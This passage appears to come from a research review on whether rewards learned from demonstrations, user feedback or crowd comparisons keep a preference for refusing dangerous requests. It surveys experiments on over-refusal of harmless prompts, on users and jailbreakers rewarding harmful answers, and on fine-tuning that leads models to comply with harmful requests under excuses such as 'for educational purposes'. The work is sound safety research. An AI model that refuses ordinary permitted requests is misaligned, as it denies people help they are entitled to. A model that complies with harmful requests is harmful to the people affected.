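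Evidence on rewards is scarcer, but one experiment suggests that safety takes more data to learn than helpfulness. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) trained two models to score answers about images, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model picked the better answer 82.2% of the time. The cost model's accuracy was 54.5% with 5,000 safety pairs, barely above chance, and 79% with 15,000. A few thousand comparisons can therefore be enough to train a good helpfulness reward but teach a cost model almost nothing about safety, even when all of its training comparisons concern safety.

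### Prompts that drop out of refusal data

Developers who add refusals to the training data often generate them with the model itself. They instruct the model to refuse a set of harmful prompts, use a classifier to check that it did, and train on the refusals that pass. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) examined what this procedure leaves out. They wanted a policy built from Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics.

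One attempt per prompt produced no acceptable refusal for 8,009 harmful prompts (19.88% of the pool). A standard pipeline would silently discard them. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions to refuse cut the failures to 79 prompts (0.20%). A repair that takes less compute is to give each failed prompt a general-purpose refusal taken from another prompt.

These gaps could be especially damaging for an inferred reward. The missing prompts are those where the model complies even when told to refuse. Its contrast samples would probably comply there too, so a demonstrated refusal would change the reward most on these prompts. On the remaining prompts, demonstrated refusals are more likely to be canceled out by refusals in the contrast samples.

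That is an inference from how the methods work, since López-Ávila and colleagues measured only policies. They also declined to rank the repair strategies by final performance. Their audit therefore shows that a fifth of the prompts can disappear, but not how much safety the policy loses as a result.

*DataRx* (2026) gives some evidence that the choice of examples can matter more than their number. The researchers fine-tuned policies on school maths mixed with examples from one of two safety datasets, Aegis or BeaverTails. A small amount of Aegis data sharply reduced the success rate of harmful requests, but adding more sometimes raised it again. Adding more BeaverTails data made the policies less safe. The suggested explanations are that BeaverTails contains noisy examples and that the Aegis selection was narrow, which may have taught the policies only a few local patterns of risk. The experiment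 does not test either explanation separately.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Training on refusals can also fail when the data includes too few harmless prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues trained one policy only on refusals of harmful political prompts, using the retry method. Its refusal rate on such prompts rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and its average rate of unsafe answers on three broader benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%.

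They then wrote harmless counterparts to the harmful prompts, on the same subject but with a different intent. Adding 4,986 of these to the single-attempt data, which has 32,405 refusals, changed the policy's behaviour on a separate set of such pairs:

| Request in the test pair | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 91.88% | 87.72% |
| Harmless counterpart | 32.94% | 4.16% |

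The policy became much better at telling the two apart, at a cost of about four points on the harmful side.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on jailbreaks, which are harmful prompts worded to get past a model's safety training. Some runs added an equal number of harmless prompts in the same style. With these added, the 8-billion-parameter model's refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, depending on the test set and how the training jailbreaks were chosen. The success rate of real jailbreaks rose from 2.1% to 5.1% in the version trained on the hardest jailbreaks, and from 3.1% to 7.9% in the version trained on random ones.

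In both experiments the harmful examples stayed the same, so their number can't explain the change. But their share of the data fell, and some of the improvement might have come from adding harmless data of any kind. López-Ávila and colleagues found that harmless prompts that look dangerous worked better than ordinary ones, but they used 11,955 dangerous-looking prompts and 5,000 ordinary ones.

In another of their comparisons, they took about 5,000 harmless prompts with answers written by an outside model, then replaced the answers with checked ones from the target model itself. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a modest rise in unsafe answers. The number and variety of requests did not cause these changes, since the two sets share nearly all their prompts.

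In reward inference, using the target model's answers to harmless prompts would make training less likely to reward detail or penalise refusals, the two tendencies that can carry over to dangerous requests. This is because those answers resemble the contrast samples. For the same reason, the reward couldn't learn from them to prefer better answers.

### What ordinary users reward

Some developers learn rewards from chatbot users instead of hired annotators, and these users often want what the model refused to provide. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2025) analysed seven preference datasets and found that users of LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance.

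Votes are a deliberate judgement, but people also react to refusals by leaving. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses chat logs to estimate how a refusal affects the chance that the user sends another message. Because language models answer with some randomness, the same model may refuse a risky prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another, and the paper compares what users do next in each case.

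Kireyev obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect. A developer who rewarded continued conversation would therefore often penalise refusals, and the size of the penalty would depend on the model and its users. The measure is imperfect because someone who keeps writing may be retrying the refused request.

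By contrast, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that refusals in LMSYS and WildChat were about equally common whether users' feedback was positive or negative, so most complaints were about poor answers. The two findings are compatible because Kireyev looked only at risky prompts, while the feedback study covered ordinary conversations, where refusals are too rare to cause many complaints. The feedback study also found that praise often came from people trying to jailbreak the model and encouraging it to go further. Positive feedback can therefore favour harmful answers even where negative feedback has little to do with refusals.

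Clicks and copying bring a different problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe an observed copy as the product of two hidden variables:

Y = Y* · T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, and T is 1 if the user would act on that preference, for example by copying the answer. Y is 1 only when Y* and T are both 1, so an answer that nobody copied may still have satisfied everyone who read it. Suppose users are equally content with a factual answer and a well-explained refusal, but copy half of the factual answers and one refusal in a hundred. A reward learned by counting uncopied answers as bad would be far lower for refusals than for factual answers.

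Wang and colleagues correct for this by estimating Y* and T separately. They prove that the resulting training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right. But the reward is still trained to match what the user wanted, so if a user asked for a poison recipe and disliked the refusal, an unbiased reward accurately reflects that dislike. Their experiments used simulated feedback, and for the safety dataset they treated annotators' harm ratings as the users' true preferences. This assumes that users dislike harmful answers, which may not hold for people who request them.

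### How WildReward corrects 572 labels

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment on this problem, because they tested a reward model and reported results for dangerous and harmless prompts separately. They trained the model on WildChat without preference pairs. Each example has one answer and a label for how satisfied the user seemed, so the data resemble demonstrations more than comparisons, except that some answers count as bad.

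A language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each user's next message and assigned one of five labels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. In a preliminary sample that used three broader labels, 82% of messages were neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive. The researchers then made two corrections:

- **Feedback mining** relabelled some neutral cases as positive when they were close in topic and time to a message with positive feedback. This added about 12,310 positive examples.
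- **Refusal validation** used gpt-oss-120b to review the negative cases and decide whether the user was complaining about a justified refusal. It corrected about 572 labels.

After discarding the remaining neutral cases, they had about 186,000 examples with scores from 1 to 4. The reward model estimates the probability that the score y exceeds each of the three lower levels, and the reward is

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x)

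If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, for example, the reward is 2.7.

Peng and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter version without each correction in turn to see what it contributed. The table gives accuracy in per cent on RM-Bench's normal comparisons.

| Training data | Chat | Should refuse | Should respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both corrections | 79.3 | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Without feedback mining | 77.3 | 68.3 | 77.5 |
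| Without refusal validation | 80.0 | 28.5 | 97.0 |
| Without either | 77.0 | 39.7 | 95.5 |

Without refusal validation, the reward ranked the harmful answer first on more than 70% of the dangerous prompts, while scoring slightly higher on chat and almost perfectly on harmless requests. The safety-loss hypothesis predicts this pattern, which depended on about 0.3% of the labels.

The exact numbers should be treated with some caution, because the should-refuse score evidently responds to other changes in the data as well. Removing feedback mining, which has no direct connection with refusals, lowered the score on dangerous prompts by 22 points, and removing both corrections lowered it less than removing refusal validation alone. But a fall of 62 points is hard to attribute to chance. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found similar sensitivity in a reward trained on preference pairs,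 where reversing a small number of safety-related labels substantially lowered its RewardBench safety score but barely affected its chat score.

Peng and colleagues' correction also makes the reward favor refusals too often. The final reward scores a refusal higher on 28% of harmless prompts, up from 3% before refusal validation. The safety preference comes from gpt-oss-120b, which classified refusals as justified or not, rather than from the users.

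The experiment shows how a reward model can learn the wrong preference from dangerous prompts in its training data. It is weaker evidence about training data without dangerous prompts, where no labels penalize justified refusals. But it suggests that whatever a reward model learned about harm in pretraining offers little protection once a few hundred labels penalize those refusals.

### When a shared safety preference survives

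People who disagree about what makes an answer good may still agree that it shouldn't cause harm. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, asked when a single reward, trained on everyone's comparisons, retains that agreement. They model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty of −K for every unsafe step. Their first theorem requires

K > 2L · max |r_user|

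where L is the number of steps and r_user is the personal reward for one step. Treat a whole answer as one step, and suppose personal taste can add or subtract up to 3 points. Taste can then create a gap of at most 6 points between two answers, so a penalty above 6 makes everyone prefer every safe answer to every unsafe one. With unlimited data, the learned reward does too.

The proof uses an earlier result about Bradley–Terry training on mixed opinions. With enough data, the reward ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, which voting theorists call the Borda count. If everybody prefers answer A to answer B, A has the higher average regardless of the relative sizes of the groups. A safety preference that every group shares can therefore survive in data that one group dominates.

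The second theorem covers disagreement. If group k supplies a share p_k of the comparisons, the learned reward adopts that group's entire ranking whenever

p_k > (n − 1) / (m + n)

Here n is the number of possible answers, and m is the smallest number of answers that group k ranks strictly between any pair on which the groups disagree. If the only possible answers are a refusal and a harmful answer, n is 2 and m is 0, so any majority decides. With ten answers and m still 0, a share above 90% guarantees the result, though a smaller share may be enough.

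Lin and Brown use this theorem to explain how one group's goals displace another's, but it applies even if the dominant group doesn't care about safety. If most of the people who judge answers to dangerous prompts prefer compliance, the learned reward can favor compliance too.

Both theorems assume that every group judges every pair of answers, but in practice people judge answers to the prompts they were given or wrote. Annotators who compare only pasta recipes do not outvote anyone on poison, however many there are, though their choices can still affect the scores of answers about poison through shared parameters. In a chat log, the people who ask for the poison are the ones who judge the answer. A group that is tiny in the whole dataset can therefore dominate on the prompts that matter for safety.

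The experiments match the theorems when everyone shares the safety preference. In simulated movement tasks, Lin and Brown gave one group ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it overvalued the majority's goals. When Lin and Brown randomly reversed some labels, policies trained with their own method became less safe but performed their tasks about as well as before.

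Another experiment used a very simple language task, in which a policy chose between answers of three types, each with safe and harmful versions. One simulated user supplied 80% of the comparisons and another 20%. Both preferred safe answers but ranked the types differently. A policy trained only on a new task's reward earned 0.95 on the task, with a safety cost of 0.24. Adding the learned reward at a weight of 0.25 only lowered the safety cost to 0.22. At a weight of 0.75, the policy was safe but did poorly on the task.

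The alternative method learns several behaviours from the comparisons that all satisfy the shared preference, and lets the policy choose only among them. It scored 0.75 without compromising safety. A reward that ranks safe answers correctly can therefore still fail to make a policy safe if another reward outweighs it.

### Amount, variety or contrast?

The evidence is strongest for adding contrasting examples, either a justified refusal marked as better than compliance or a harmful request paired with a similar harmless one. WildReward's 572 corrections changed the ranking of refusals more than one would expect from adding more data alone. In *Safety for Whom?*, fewer than 5,000 harmless counterparts removed most of the over-refusal near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Adding refusals without such counterparts tends to make the model refuse more across all requests.

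Using a wider variety of dangerous prompts plausibly helps, but the evidence is less direct because no experiment here changed only the range of those prompts. The amount of data clearly matters when there is very little, as the near-chance cost model in *Safe RLHF-V* shows. Beyond that point, the effect of adding more data depends on the quality of the examples and the rest of the mix.

This ranking comes mostly from policies and from rewards trained on labelled judgements. For a reward inferred from demonstrations, two counts are a better guide than the percentage of refusals in the corpus: the number of dangerous prompts on which the demonstrator refuses and the model complies, and the number of similar harmless prompts on which both answer. The percentage is a poor guide because it includes refusals that the model already gives, which cancel out.

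## Is this the same as the tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness?

Training a language model to avoid harm can make it less helpful, and training it to be helpful can make it less safe. A reward that ranks good recipes above bad ones, but also ranks instructions for making poison above a refusal, may be an example of this tradeoff, depending on what the training data contain.

When two goals conflict, the data contain evidence about both, but the reward can improve on one only by getting worse on the other. An omission means the data contain no evidence about one goal, so the inferred reward doesn't reflect it. For instance, a corpus of pasta recipes omits the preference for refusing to help a poisoner but does not conflict with it.

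Adding safety examples should make the model safer but less helpful if the two goals conflict, whereas it should improve safety with little loss of helpfulness if safety was only missing from the data. Developers can fix an omission with better data, but if the goals conflict, they have to decide how much helpfulness to give up.

### The first detailed measurements

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic measured the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their dataset later supplied the demonstrations for RFT. To build it, they had crowdworkers chat with language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters, and choose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, the crowdworkers asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness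 data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, and the other reply then counted as the better one in training. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

Bai and colleagues then trained reward models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. Those trained on mixtures learned both, and the larger models were less sensitive to the proportions.

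They took the below-chance scores as evidence that the two goals conflict. But leaving dangerous prompts out of the training comparisons can produce the same result, if habits learned on harmless prompts carry over to dangerous ones. A reward that had learned nothing relevant to dangerous requests would score about 50% on them. A much lower score means the helpfulness comparisons taught it something that favors the wrong answer, such as giving higher scores to detailed, willing replies. Training on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons worked, so the two sets of preferences are compatible for a reward that can distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones.

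The mixture experiment cannot isolate the effect of adding safety data on helpfulness, because every mixture had 42,000 comparisons in total, so more harmlessness data meant less helpfulness data. A second experiment kept all the data and changed only the weight given to the harmlessness comparisons. Increasing that weight tenfold reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The two goals therefore did conflict, but much less in the larger model. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

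Another of their experiments suggests that a model can detect an unusual request without any safety data. They measured how far the model's internal representation of a prompt lay from its representations of helpfulness prompts, and they built this detector without any harmlessness prompts. At the best layer of the largest model, a prompt from the harmlessness data was further away than a helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. The distance measures unfamiliarity, not danger, but the result fits the idea that helpfulness data leave out the preference for how to answer, while the model can already distinguish the request.

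Some early policies trained with reinforcement learning also gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and is easier to learn than being helpful.

The way Bai and colleagues collected the data made this worse. Because crowdworkers kept choosing the more harmful reply, conversations deteriorated, and the dataset rarely showed an excellent response to a dangerous request. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. Their harmlessness data also showed only what to avoid, not what to do instead.

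Anthropic's researchers concluded that the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness came partly from how the data was collected but was also real, and that caution may slightly reduce performance. In their follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), they tried to train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive.

### Why Llama 2 had two reward models

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety when it built the Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) gives two reasons. Helpfulness and safety sometimes trade off, which may make a single reward model harder to train. A single model would also have to learn both to pick the better answer and to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones, and each task is easier with its own model.

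The report gives two answers for which the helpfulness and safety rewards differ sharply. An explanation of how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. These examples don't rule out a safe answer to either prompt that also scores well for helpfulness.

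The accuracy figures are fairly weak evidence of conflict. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model picked the better answer 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%, whereas Bai and colleagues' helpfulness-only reward scored far below chance on the equivalent test. Meta's helpfulness model most likely did better because its training mix included some safety data. If the test resembled the rest of Meta's safety data, it was also a poor measure of how well a model tells safe answers from unsafe ones, because only 18% of comparisons in that data had one of each. The figures also compare two specialised models, so they don't show how much a single reward would have lost.

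### Where the cost of safety data falls

Meta also ran an experiment close to the test described at the start of this section. The developers trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, and varied how many of about 100,000 safety examples they added, from none to all. With more safety data, safety scores rose considerably and the average helpfulness score stayed the same, as one would expect if safety had been missing. The developers suggest that the helpfulness score didn't fall because they already had enough helpfulness data.

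But false refusals became more common as the safety data increased. They remained very rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05% with all the safety data, but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that the developers had chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found a similar pattern in rewards. They trained 54 reward models from small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 language models, using Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data or both. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The last row is the plain mean of their 17 helpfulness tests, some of which have more than two possible answers.

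| Test | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, should respond | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| Refusals, dangerous | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Mean of helpfulness tests | 51.3 | 43.9 | 50.3 |

Adding the harmlessness data to the helpfulness data lowered helpfulness scores by about one point overall, though scores on individual tests rose or fell by as much as seven points. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, it lowered the score by more than 27 points.

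Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two goals interfere, because rewards trained on both often do worse than rewards trained on one. That comparison is partly misleading, because the harmlessness-only rewards reach 98.7% on the prompts they should refuse by scoring refusal higher on almost every prompt, including 94% of the harmless ones. Averaged over the two XSTest rows, rewards trained on either goal alone score about 52% or less and the mixed rewards score 75%, so only the mixed rewards learned much about which requests to refuse. The mixed rewards' 41.6% on dangerous requests is stronger evidence of interference, since it is below chance despite all the harmlessness data.

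The researchers also examined neurons inside the models. About half of the neurons most active for one goal were also among the most active for the other, compared with about 30% for random selections. The researchers then copied the activity of these shared neurons from the specialised rewards into the mixed one. On safety tests, copying from the helpfulness reward and from the harmlessness reward tended to push the mixed reward's accuracy in opposite directions. This is direct evidence of conflict inside a reward model, but these models are small, and Bai and colleagues found that the conflict shrinks as models get larger.

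The reward that Peng and colleagues trained on WildChat follows the same pattern. Correcting the labels on justified refusals barely affected chat, but it made the reward favour refusals more often on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

Even near the boundary, the loss of helpfulness is partly due to a lack of harmless examples. When López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless counterparts to their dangerous political prompts, most of the over-refusal disappeared, while performance on the harmful prompts fell by about four points. That drop is a better estimate of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in their experiment than the original over-refusal.

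### Safe answers that are not refusals

The conflict also depends on what counts as a safe answer. If refusing is the only one, then being safe on a dangerous request means giving the user nothing. OpenAI researchers tested an alternative. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained models to give as much help as a safety policy allows. The reward for an answer is

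r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. With invented numbers, full instructions for something dangerous might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would get 0.1, and a safe answer that offers general information and alternatives might get 0.6. Under this reward, the most helpful safe answer is better than a bare refusal.

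The researchers compared two models with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. They trained one to refuse or comply and the other to give safe completions. Independent reviewers then compared the models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Reviewers' judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers judged safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
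| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Helpfulness rose a great deal and safety did not fall. This would have been impossible if models trained to refuse were already as helpful as a safe model can be, so part of the earlier tradeoff must have come from how developers defined and trained safety.

An automated evaluation on about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. On openly malicious prompts, the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. This somewhat overstates the new method's gain, because hard refusals get the lowest mark on that scale, while answers get credit for the safety advice and alternatives that the method trains the model to offer. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, a drop that Yuan and colleagues attribute to less severe failures.

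*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) suggests why the gain was possible. It measured both the harm in an answer and its relevance to the request. Answers that escalated the harm had the highest possible relevance, while generic refusals had the lowest relevance of any answers. A learned reward that favours relevance would penalise such refusals heavily, but need not penalise a safe answer that addresses the user's problem.

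Most reward benchmarks can't detect this difference. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) points out that safety evaluations have traditionally counted refusal as the only correct response to an unsafe request. RewardBench's should-refuse items compare a refusal with a harmful answer, so they don't show where a reward would rank a third answer that is both safe and useful.

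### How much conflict remains?

No change to the data would remove all of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that advises a defender and an attacker who want opposite outcomes. Its example is someone who asks what a hostile coworker might say to upset them. A list of tactics would help that person prepare, but it would help the coworker just as much.

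Their main theorem considers an AI that doesn't know who is asking, so its advice is available to both attacker and defender. It covers a broad class of games in which the attacker can work out anything the defender can. If the AI always gives the defender enough to find the best defence, the attacker can always use the same advice to find the best attack. The proof shows that knowing the best defence makes the best attack much easier to compute.

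The theorem's standard is demanding because it requires the best possible help in every game. In another result from the same paper, the AI can help the defender fully without helping the attacker, provided it reveals only part of what it knows. This is close to the idea behind safe completions. The two papers are therefore compatible. Careful answers can reduce the conflict, but no way of answering can remove it from every request.

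Measured tradeoffs can also overstate the conflict between the goals. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models to use simulated tools for tasks such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. Plaut used DPO to train them for safety, helpfulness, one after the other, or both at once. Across all these versions, safer models were less helpful, and a straight line explained 77% of the variation. Training for both at once only produced another point on the line.

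Yet some behaviour in the training data scored well on both safety and helpfulness, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options. Across that data, the two scores were almost uncorrelated. The tradeoff therefore seems to come from what models learned in training, and Plaut notes that methods designed for several goals might do better than plain DPO.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) tested such a method by training Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with five different weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The results trace out a frontier, the best combinations a method can reach. Methods aimed at the most harmlessness usually lost a lot of helpfulness, while the new method reached better combinations. A better reward can have a similar effect. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*,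 report a better balance of the two in models trained with a reward model that takes a written safety policy as input and grades the severity of violations. If a new method or reward can move the frontier, the goals themselves allow better combinations than the old frontier showed.

### Telling them apart in an inferred reward

None of these experiments used a reward inferred from demonstrations alone, but they suggest how to test one. A researcher would keep all the helpfulness demonstrations and add dangerous requests with safe answers, along with similar harmless requests that the demonstrator answers. The researcher would then score the model separately on ordinary chat, dangerous requests, and harmless requests that look dangerous.

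If accuracy on dangerous requests rises and the other two scores hold steady, the original problem was an omission. If the goals conflict, one of the other scores would drop, and drop further as the safety demonstrations get more weight. The researcher should check whether more harmless counterparts or a larger model would prevent the drop before attributing it to a conflict between the goals.

A third possible outcome is that nothing changes. This would not be evidence of conflict, because the demonstrated refusals may have been cancelled out by refusals in the contrast samples.

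The score on dangerous requests before any safety data are added is not enough to distinguish omission from a tradeoff. The success of Bai and colleagues' mixtures shows that omission is compatible with a score near chance or far below it.

One advantage of demonstrations over comparisons is that a demonstrator can write the hostage negotiator's reply, whereas a labeller can only choose between the answers on offer, which may both be poor. Meta's annotators wrote such demonstrations for Llama 2, with answers that addressed the danger, explained the risks and added useful information where possible. After training on a few thousand such examples, the model often wrote more detailed safe answers than the average annotator did.

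Such answers should also reduce the conflict inside the reward, because detail then counts in favour of safe answers as well as helpful ones. In the earlier three-feature illustration, the demonstrated refusals had no detail, and about 19% of the prompts had to be harmful before a refusal outscored compliance. If the refusals have a detail of 0.6, that threshold drops to about 13%. But the reward also starts to favour detailed refusals of harmless requests sooner, once about 24% of prompts are harmful, so harmless counterparts are still necessary.

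Higher chat scores alongside lower safety scores don't show whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. The endogenous reward, for example, scored higher than Skywork on chat and lower on safety. A conflict could produce this pattern, but so could more evidence about chat and less about safety, or a difference between the underlying models. To show a conflict, someone would have to add safety data to the reward with the higher chat score and find that its chat score fell.

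## Does a reward without safety preferences produce an unsafe model?

A faulty reward affects a model's answers only when a developer trains the model on it or uses it to choose between answers. Even then, the model may still refuse dangerous requests. The KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model that may already refuse them, and the training prompts may not include any dangerous requests.

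If a reward scores a refusal and a harmful answer equally, whether the policy refuses depends on the reference model. Scoring the harmful answer higher pushes the policy towards compliance, by an amount that depends on β, the length of training and the prompts used.

Nobody appears to have trained a policy on a reward inferred only from helpfulness demonstrations and then measured how often it refuses. The available safety measurements come from similar kinds of training, which used user reactions, automatically checked maths, agreement among a model's own answers, or demonstrations with no separate reward.

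### How a reference model supplies or cancels safety

Li and colleagues, who proposed AIHF, analysed the standard pipeline for a single prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. Supervised fine-tuning gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the demonstrations. The same policy can be written as a softmax of an implied reward R_D, which is β times the logarithm of that share, plus a constant. Preference pairs supply a second reward, R_P. Reinforcement learning takes the fine-tuned model as its reference, so the best policy is

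π(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) · exp(R_P(y) / β) ∝ exp( (R_D(y) + R_P(y)) / β )

The trained policy is therefore the softmax of the sum of the two rewards, R_P and R_D. The policy can still get a safety preference from R_D if R_P lacks it, and R_D can outweigh a good safety preference in R_P.

With only two possible answers, adding the rewards means multiplying the odds. Suppose 95% of the demonstrations are refusals (odds of 19 to 1), but the refusal wins only a quarter of the comparisons (odds of 1 to 3). The policy's odds of refusing are then 19 to 3, so it refuses about 86% of the time. The table gives this case and four others, all with invented numbers. In the last column, the developer learns R_P as before but then cuts the KL coefficient to a fifth of its previous value, so R_P counts five times as much.

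| Demonstrations that refuse | Comparisons the refusal wins | Refusal rate after training | Refusal rate with a fifth of the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 25% | 86% | 7% |
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 95% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 25% | 2% | under 0.1% |

When the comparisons split evenly, R_P contains no safety preference, so the policy refuses exactly as often as its reference model, however strong the penalty is. In the second row, the reward favours compliance, but most refusals remain until the penalty is weakened. In the fourth row, demonstrations that comply cancel the effect of a strong safety preference in R_P, and weakening the penalty restores its effect. A strong penalty preserves the reference model's behaviour whether or not that behaviour is safe.

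Because the sum doesn't account for how much data each reward was learned from, a few bad comparisons can offset many good demonstrations. If 95 of 100 demonstrations refuse but refusing is preferred in only one of ten comparisons, the standard policy refuses 68% of the time. AIHF's policy, which weights the two datasets by size, refuses 87% of the time.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, there are 50 possible answers and the demonstrations omit the last few. Supervised fine-tuning gives the omitted answers a probability of zero, and no finite R_P can raise that probability, because the formula multiplies by it. If every demonstration for a dangerous prompt complies, refusal is an omitted answer. A real language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so a strong reward could in principle restore refusals. But reinforcement learning learns from answers that the policy generates,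 and a policy that refuses once in a million attempts will almost never generate a refusal to reward.

The analysis extends to inferred rewards. Any reference model that gives every answer nonzero probability is the softmax of β · log π₀, so this term can replace R_D, and the inferred reward can replace R_P. If a chat model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, this term favours refusal by about 4.6β. The inferred reward would have to favour compliance by more than that before the trained policy complied more than half the time. This margin is large when β = 1 but less than 0.05 when β = 0.01.

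### Fine-tuning can weaken the reference model first

This protection fails if the reference model has already lost its refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) and *RefusalGuard* (2026) both report that fine-tuning on benign data can weaken a model's refusals. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the same demonstrations they use to infer the reward, so a single corpus can weaken safety in both the reward and the reference model.

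The demonstrations need not involve anything dangerous. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models with 8 to 20 billion parameters on 20,480 maths problems, making eight passes through the data. Another model had written the answers, each with a long stretch of reasoning before the final solution. For comparison, the researchers trained separate copies of the three models on the same data with the reasoning deleted. They then tested all the models on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

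Training on the reasoning made all three models answer a substantially larger share of harmful requests, while training without it had a much smaller effect. Before fine-tuning, the models often gave a short refusal, which suggests that a pretrained model can supply some safety without chat tuning. After training on the reasoning, they tended to start with warnings, justify answering with an excuse such as "for educational purposes", and then comply. A rule-based search found such excuses in 67.3% of responses after training with the reasoning, 31.0% after training without it, and 6.3% before fine-tuning.

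Ren and colleagues suggest that the models learned to keep looking for a way round obstacles, and that a refusal became another obstacle. Because the problems were matched, the maths can't explain the difference. The length of the solutions still could, since those with reasoning contain far more text to imitate and may have moved the models further from where they started.

This experiment involved no separate reward, but it is still related to reward inference because *Beyond Imitation* proved that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of IRL. In that formal sense, the fine-tuned models are the best policies for a reward inferred from maths demonstrations. An endogenous reward read from one of these models would rank answers by the model's altered probabilities. Nobody has extracted and tested such a reward, so the size of any error in its rankings is unknown.

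Chat models can lose safety in the same way. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails, and a classifier labeled 9.9% of its answers harmful. The figures were 27.5% and 50.3% for two models that other developers had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on reasoning demonstrations.

How far training moves a model from its starting point seems to affect how safe it remains. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its starting point, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. Methods that train on the model's own answers, such as reinforcement learning, matched supervised fine-tuning on the new task with a smaller divergence. That finding concerns forgetting in general, but *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*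 (2026) applies a similar idea to safety. It tracked a safety reward as fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, moved Mistral and Qwen models away from their starting points. Safety training designed to withstand later changes preserved more of the reward.

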